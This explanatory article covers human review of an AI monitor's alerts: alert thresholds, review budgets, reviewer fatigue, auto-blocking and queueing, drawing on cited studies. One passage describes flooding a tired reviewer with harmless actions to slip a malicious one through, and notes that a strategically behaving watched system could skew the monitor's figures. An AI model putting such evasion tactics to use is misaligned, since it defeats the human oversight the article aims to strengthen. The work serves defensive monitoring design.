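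While there are more alerts than the team's 50 daily reviews, the team catches 50 × precision × 0.9 real problems a day, so extra sensitivity helps only if it doesn't lower precision. Once every alert gets a review, precision no longer affects the number caught, and the team catches 90 percent of the real problems the monitor flags. The best threshold is therefore the one that produces about 50 alerts a day. A bigger team would catch more with the loose setting once it could do about 81 reviews a day.

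*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for services such as medical screening, where low-value cases can crowd out high-value ones. In its example, 10 percent of people ask for an appointment unprompted and 60 percent ask if a model flags them. With 100 people and only 10 appointments, given out at random, flagging the top 30 is better than flagging the top 40. With 40 appointments, flagging the top 60 is best, because flagging fewer would leave some unused.

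They also ran a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. One model did up to 22.8 percent better than another with a higher AUC, the usual score for how well a model ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including those that would produce far more alerts than staff could handle.

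### Reviewing the most suspicious alerts first

Picking alerts at random ignores useful information if the monitor gives each action a suspicion score. If the loose and strict settings are two thresholds on the same score, the strict monitor's 37 alerts are the 37 most suspicious of the loose monitor's 109. A team that reviews the loose monitor's alerts from most to least suspicious covers those 37 first and has 13 reviews left for the other 72, which include 2.5 harmful actions. Even if the scores rank those 72 no better than chance, the team catches another 0.4 harmful actions a day, for a total of 6.7.

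The loose monitor is now slightly better than the strict one, because the review budget, rather than the threshold, determines how many alerts people review. The score's ranking of alerts around 50th place matters much more than its ranking of the rest. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends judging a ranking of security alerts by how well it performs on the number analysts can handle in a day.

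A plausible way of ranking answers for review can miss many of the errors a model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to choose which of a language model's answers to financial questions a person should check. When reviewers could check 20 percent of the answers, ranking by signs of uncertainty in the model's output caught only 7 to 25 percent of the confident errors. Checking a random 20 percent would have caught about 20 percent. Classifiers that used the model's internal activity caught 26 to 40 percent.

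Ranking also works only if the alerts are available to compare. Alerts come in throughout the day, and a team that reviews each one as it arrives may use up its budget before the worst one appears. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded attacks through an intrusion detector with a limit on alerts. In one case, a limit of ten dropped both true alerts because earlier alerts had filled the queue. In another, a limit of ten kept both attacks, but a limit of five lost both. These individual cases don't show how often a limit causes misses.

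Giving each hour a share of the review budget is a poor solution because harmful actions may cluster. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of payment fraud with a limited number of analysts, compared flagging the top share of recent payments with flagging payments above a set probability of fraud. Both policies accounted for the backlog. With half the usual number of analysts, the simulation's measure of losses was 0.40 for the top-share policy and 0.31 for the set-probability policy. The top-share policy sent analysts alerts even in quiet hours, and more of its alerts expired before anyone read them.

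### When more reviews catch less

So far, the team has stopped at 50 reviews. A manager might tell it to read all 109 alerts anyway. Suppose the reviewers then hurry, and the catch rate for the whole day falls by one percentage point for each review beyond 50:

| Reviews a day | Catch rate | Caught, random order | Caught, most suspicious first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 70 | 70% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
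| 90 | 50% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 109 | 31% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

If the team picks alerts at random, reviewing more of them helps up to about 70. If it starts with the most suspicious alerts, every review beyond 50 does more harm than good, because the extra alerts are the least likely to be harmful and reading them takes attention away from the more suspicious ones.

The result depends on how fast the catch rate falls. Reading all 109 alerts beats reading the ranked 50 if the rate stays above about 71 percent. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* gives one estimate that radiologists who double their reading speed miss 25 percent more. If the same were true of the team's reviewers, doubling their reviews to 100 would lower the catch rate only from 90 to 87.5 percent. They would catch about 8.0 harmful actions a day, so the manager would be right.

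Other evidence suggests that the kind of load matters as well as the amount. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed more than a million reminders that software had shown to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats, but the number of patients or visits made no difference. Accepting a reminder isn't the same as judging it correctly, and the clinicians may have differed in other ways. Still, a team could try merging repeated alerts about the same action before hiring more reviewers.

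Reviewers of AI-written code also change over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also left about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines, which suggests that the code waited longer for review and then got less attention. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

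The precision of the pile also affects the catch rate. A meta-analysis of 29 publications on searching for targets in images, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), found that people become much more inclined to answer "no target" when targets are rare, though no worse at telling targets from other objects. In some earlier experiments, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. The effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that people rarely get at work. Reviewers may therefore miss more when one in 11 alerts is harmful than when one in five is. If so, assuming a 90 percent catch rate for both monitors makes the loose one look better than it is.

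### The "Oversight Has a Capacity" model

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies a model of reviewer fatigue to AI coding agents. The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then gets worse by two percentage points per review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. After n reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With C at 50, the reviewer catches 80 percent of dangerous actions after 60 reviews and only 20 percent after 90.

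Turan tested the model on 125 possible actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions sent to the reviewer that let the least danger through:

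| Capacity (C) | Best share to send | Danger let through at best share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending everything for review was worse than sending about two-thirds. If the monitor sends too little, it lets dangerous actions run, and if it sends too much, the reviewer gets tired and approves them.

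Turan warns that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is a modeling result, not a finding about real people. All the results come from the same 125 actions, about two-thirds of which are dangerous, whereas in the team's case one in 1,000 is. The labels are also open to dispute, because three AI personas with different attitudes to risk classified the same actions and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

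The order of the reviews also matters. In Turan's formula, a review never affects the ones before it, so extra alerts do harm only when they come ahead of a dangerous action. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, the extra alerts would come last, and sending more of them would never reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. The formula therefore fits actions that need an answer as they arise better than it fits a batch that can be reviewed later. The results in the table for hurried reviewers differ because they rest on the assumption that a long list lowers the quality of every review, including the first.

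Turan credits the idea of modeling fatigue this way to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Their software learns whether a person or an AI should classify each image, based partly on how many images the person has already classified. The reviewers, who are also simulated, improve during a warm-up and then tire. Another simulation, in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), found that the best policy for approval prompts depended on the assumed rate of fatigue. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the important ones.

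An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a monitor sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, such an attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A monitor that sent 26 percent prevented the attack until there had been about 100 harmless actions. The worked case treats sensitivity, the reviewers' catch rate and the timing of harmful actions as fixed and independent. That assumption would fail if the watched system behaved strategically, because the system could influence all three.

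### Blocking the most suspicious actions automatically

The team can save reviews by giving the monitor authority to act on the clearest cases. Suppose that six of the strict monitor's 37 alerts have very high scores, and that four of those six are harmful. The monitor blocks these six, people review the other 31, and everything else runs. The table compares this with two simpler policies, assuming that reviewers never stop a harmless action:

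| | Review all 37 | Block 6, review 31 | Block all 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Reviews | 37 | 31 | 0 |
| Average wait for a decision | 37 minutes | 25 minutes | none |

Blocking the top six stops only 0.4 more harmful actions a day, because good reviewers would have caught most of them anyway. The number stopped would rise from 4.2 to 5.8 if reviewers caught 60 percent, as participants in the permission study did, and from about 1.0 to 4.4 if they caught 14 percent. Letting the monitor act on its own therefore helps most when a team's reviewers are unreliable.

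The threshold rule compares acting with doing nothing, but here the alternative is a review. For the top six, blocking prevents 0.4 more harmful actions a day than reviewing does, but causes two false blocks. That is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than five times as bad as a false block, even without counting the time saved. For the other 31, blocking would prevent 0.3 more harmful actions a day and cause 28 false blocks, so a harmful action would have to be more than 93 times as bad. Many teams would sensibly block the first group and review the second.

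Content moderation can use a similar arrangement. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models a system in which software passes clearly safe posts and people review the rest, and notes that a second threshold could remove clearly toxic posts automatically.

### What happens to an action while it waits

The waiting times in the table assume that one person can do 50 reviews in an eight-hour day, that alerts arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. Under a standard queueing formula, the average time from alert to decision is 480/(50 − n) minutes, where n is the number of alerts a day. Taking six alerts a day away from the reviewer cuts the wait from 37 minutes to 25. With 45 alerts a day the wait would be 96 minutes, and with 50 or more the backlog would keep growing.

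Using the whole budget therefore slows the work if the agent can't continue without an answer. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) note that every case sent to a person delays all the cases behind it. They prove that, in their model, the threshold for sending a case should rise as the backlog grows and fall as the AI becomes less reliable. Past a certain volume, no threshold both keeps the queue under control and maintains safety. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organization over its review budget should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

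An agent can work on something else while one of its actions waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the proposed action with all its details and, when a person approves it, resumes the action exactly where it stopped.

Circumstances may change while a request waits for review. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old test files, a colleague saves new data there 20 minutes later, and the reviewer then approves the request. Running the saved request would delete the new data. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approved action must go through another automatic check before it can run. Wang and colleagues warn that any check becomes outdated unless the software ties it to the version of the file or database that the reviewer saw.

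The team also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a review request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets an organization either cancel the action after a time limit or keep holding it. Canceling blocks harmless actions when their review is slow, even though no reviewer rejected them. Letting the action run after the time limit would avoid that, but harmful actions would then get through whenever reviewers fell behind.

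### Using the spare reviews

With the strict monitor, the team has 13 reviews left each day. It could use them to check random actions that the monitor did not flag and find out what it misses. Three of the 9,963 unflagged actions each day are harmful, so 13 random picks a day would include a harmful one every 255 days on average (13 × 3/9,963, or about 0.004 a day). After months of seeing only harmless actions, the reviewer might not recognize it.

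Even after a year of such checks, the team would learn little about how many harmful actions a fairly good monitor misses. If they examined 4,745 random actions over the year and found nothing harmful, the monitor could still be missing about six harmful actions a day. The checks are better at revealing a serious failure. If the monitor were missing 100 harmful actions a day, the team would find one about every eight days.

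Reviewing the next 13 alerts on the loose monitor's list would yield far more, about one catch every two and a half days. But the flagged actions would join the queue and lengthen the wait for the rest. The team could avoid this by letting them run and reviewing them afterward, but by then it might be too late to undo the harm. Reviewers can do random checks of completed actions when they are less busy.

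The team can also use the spare reviews to test the reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known bad actions into the pile and counting how many the reviewers catch. At 13 a day, the team would have 390 results in a month, enough to measure a catch rate of 90 percent to within about three percentage points. This measurement would replace the most doubtful number in the worked case. The planted actions must be unable to run even if a reviewer approves them.

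Planted actions may also keep reviewers alert, because they raise the share of harmful items in the pile from 19 to 40 percent. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a rare letter T among L-like shapes. They found more of the Ts in the regular trials when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and showed them where it was. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If a team plants only dangerous deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at catching deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

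The main alternative to planting test cases is getting a second opinion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. The 13 spare reviews would allow a second check of only about a third of the strict monitor's alerts.
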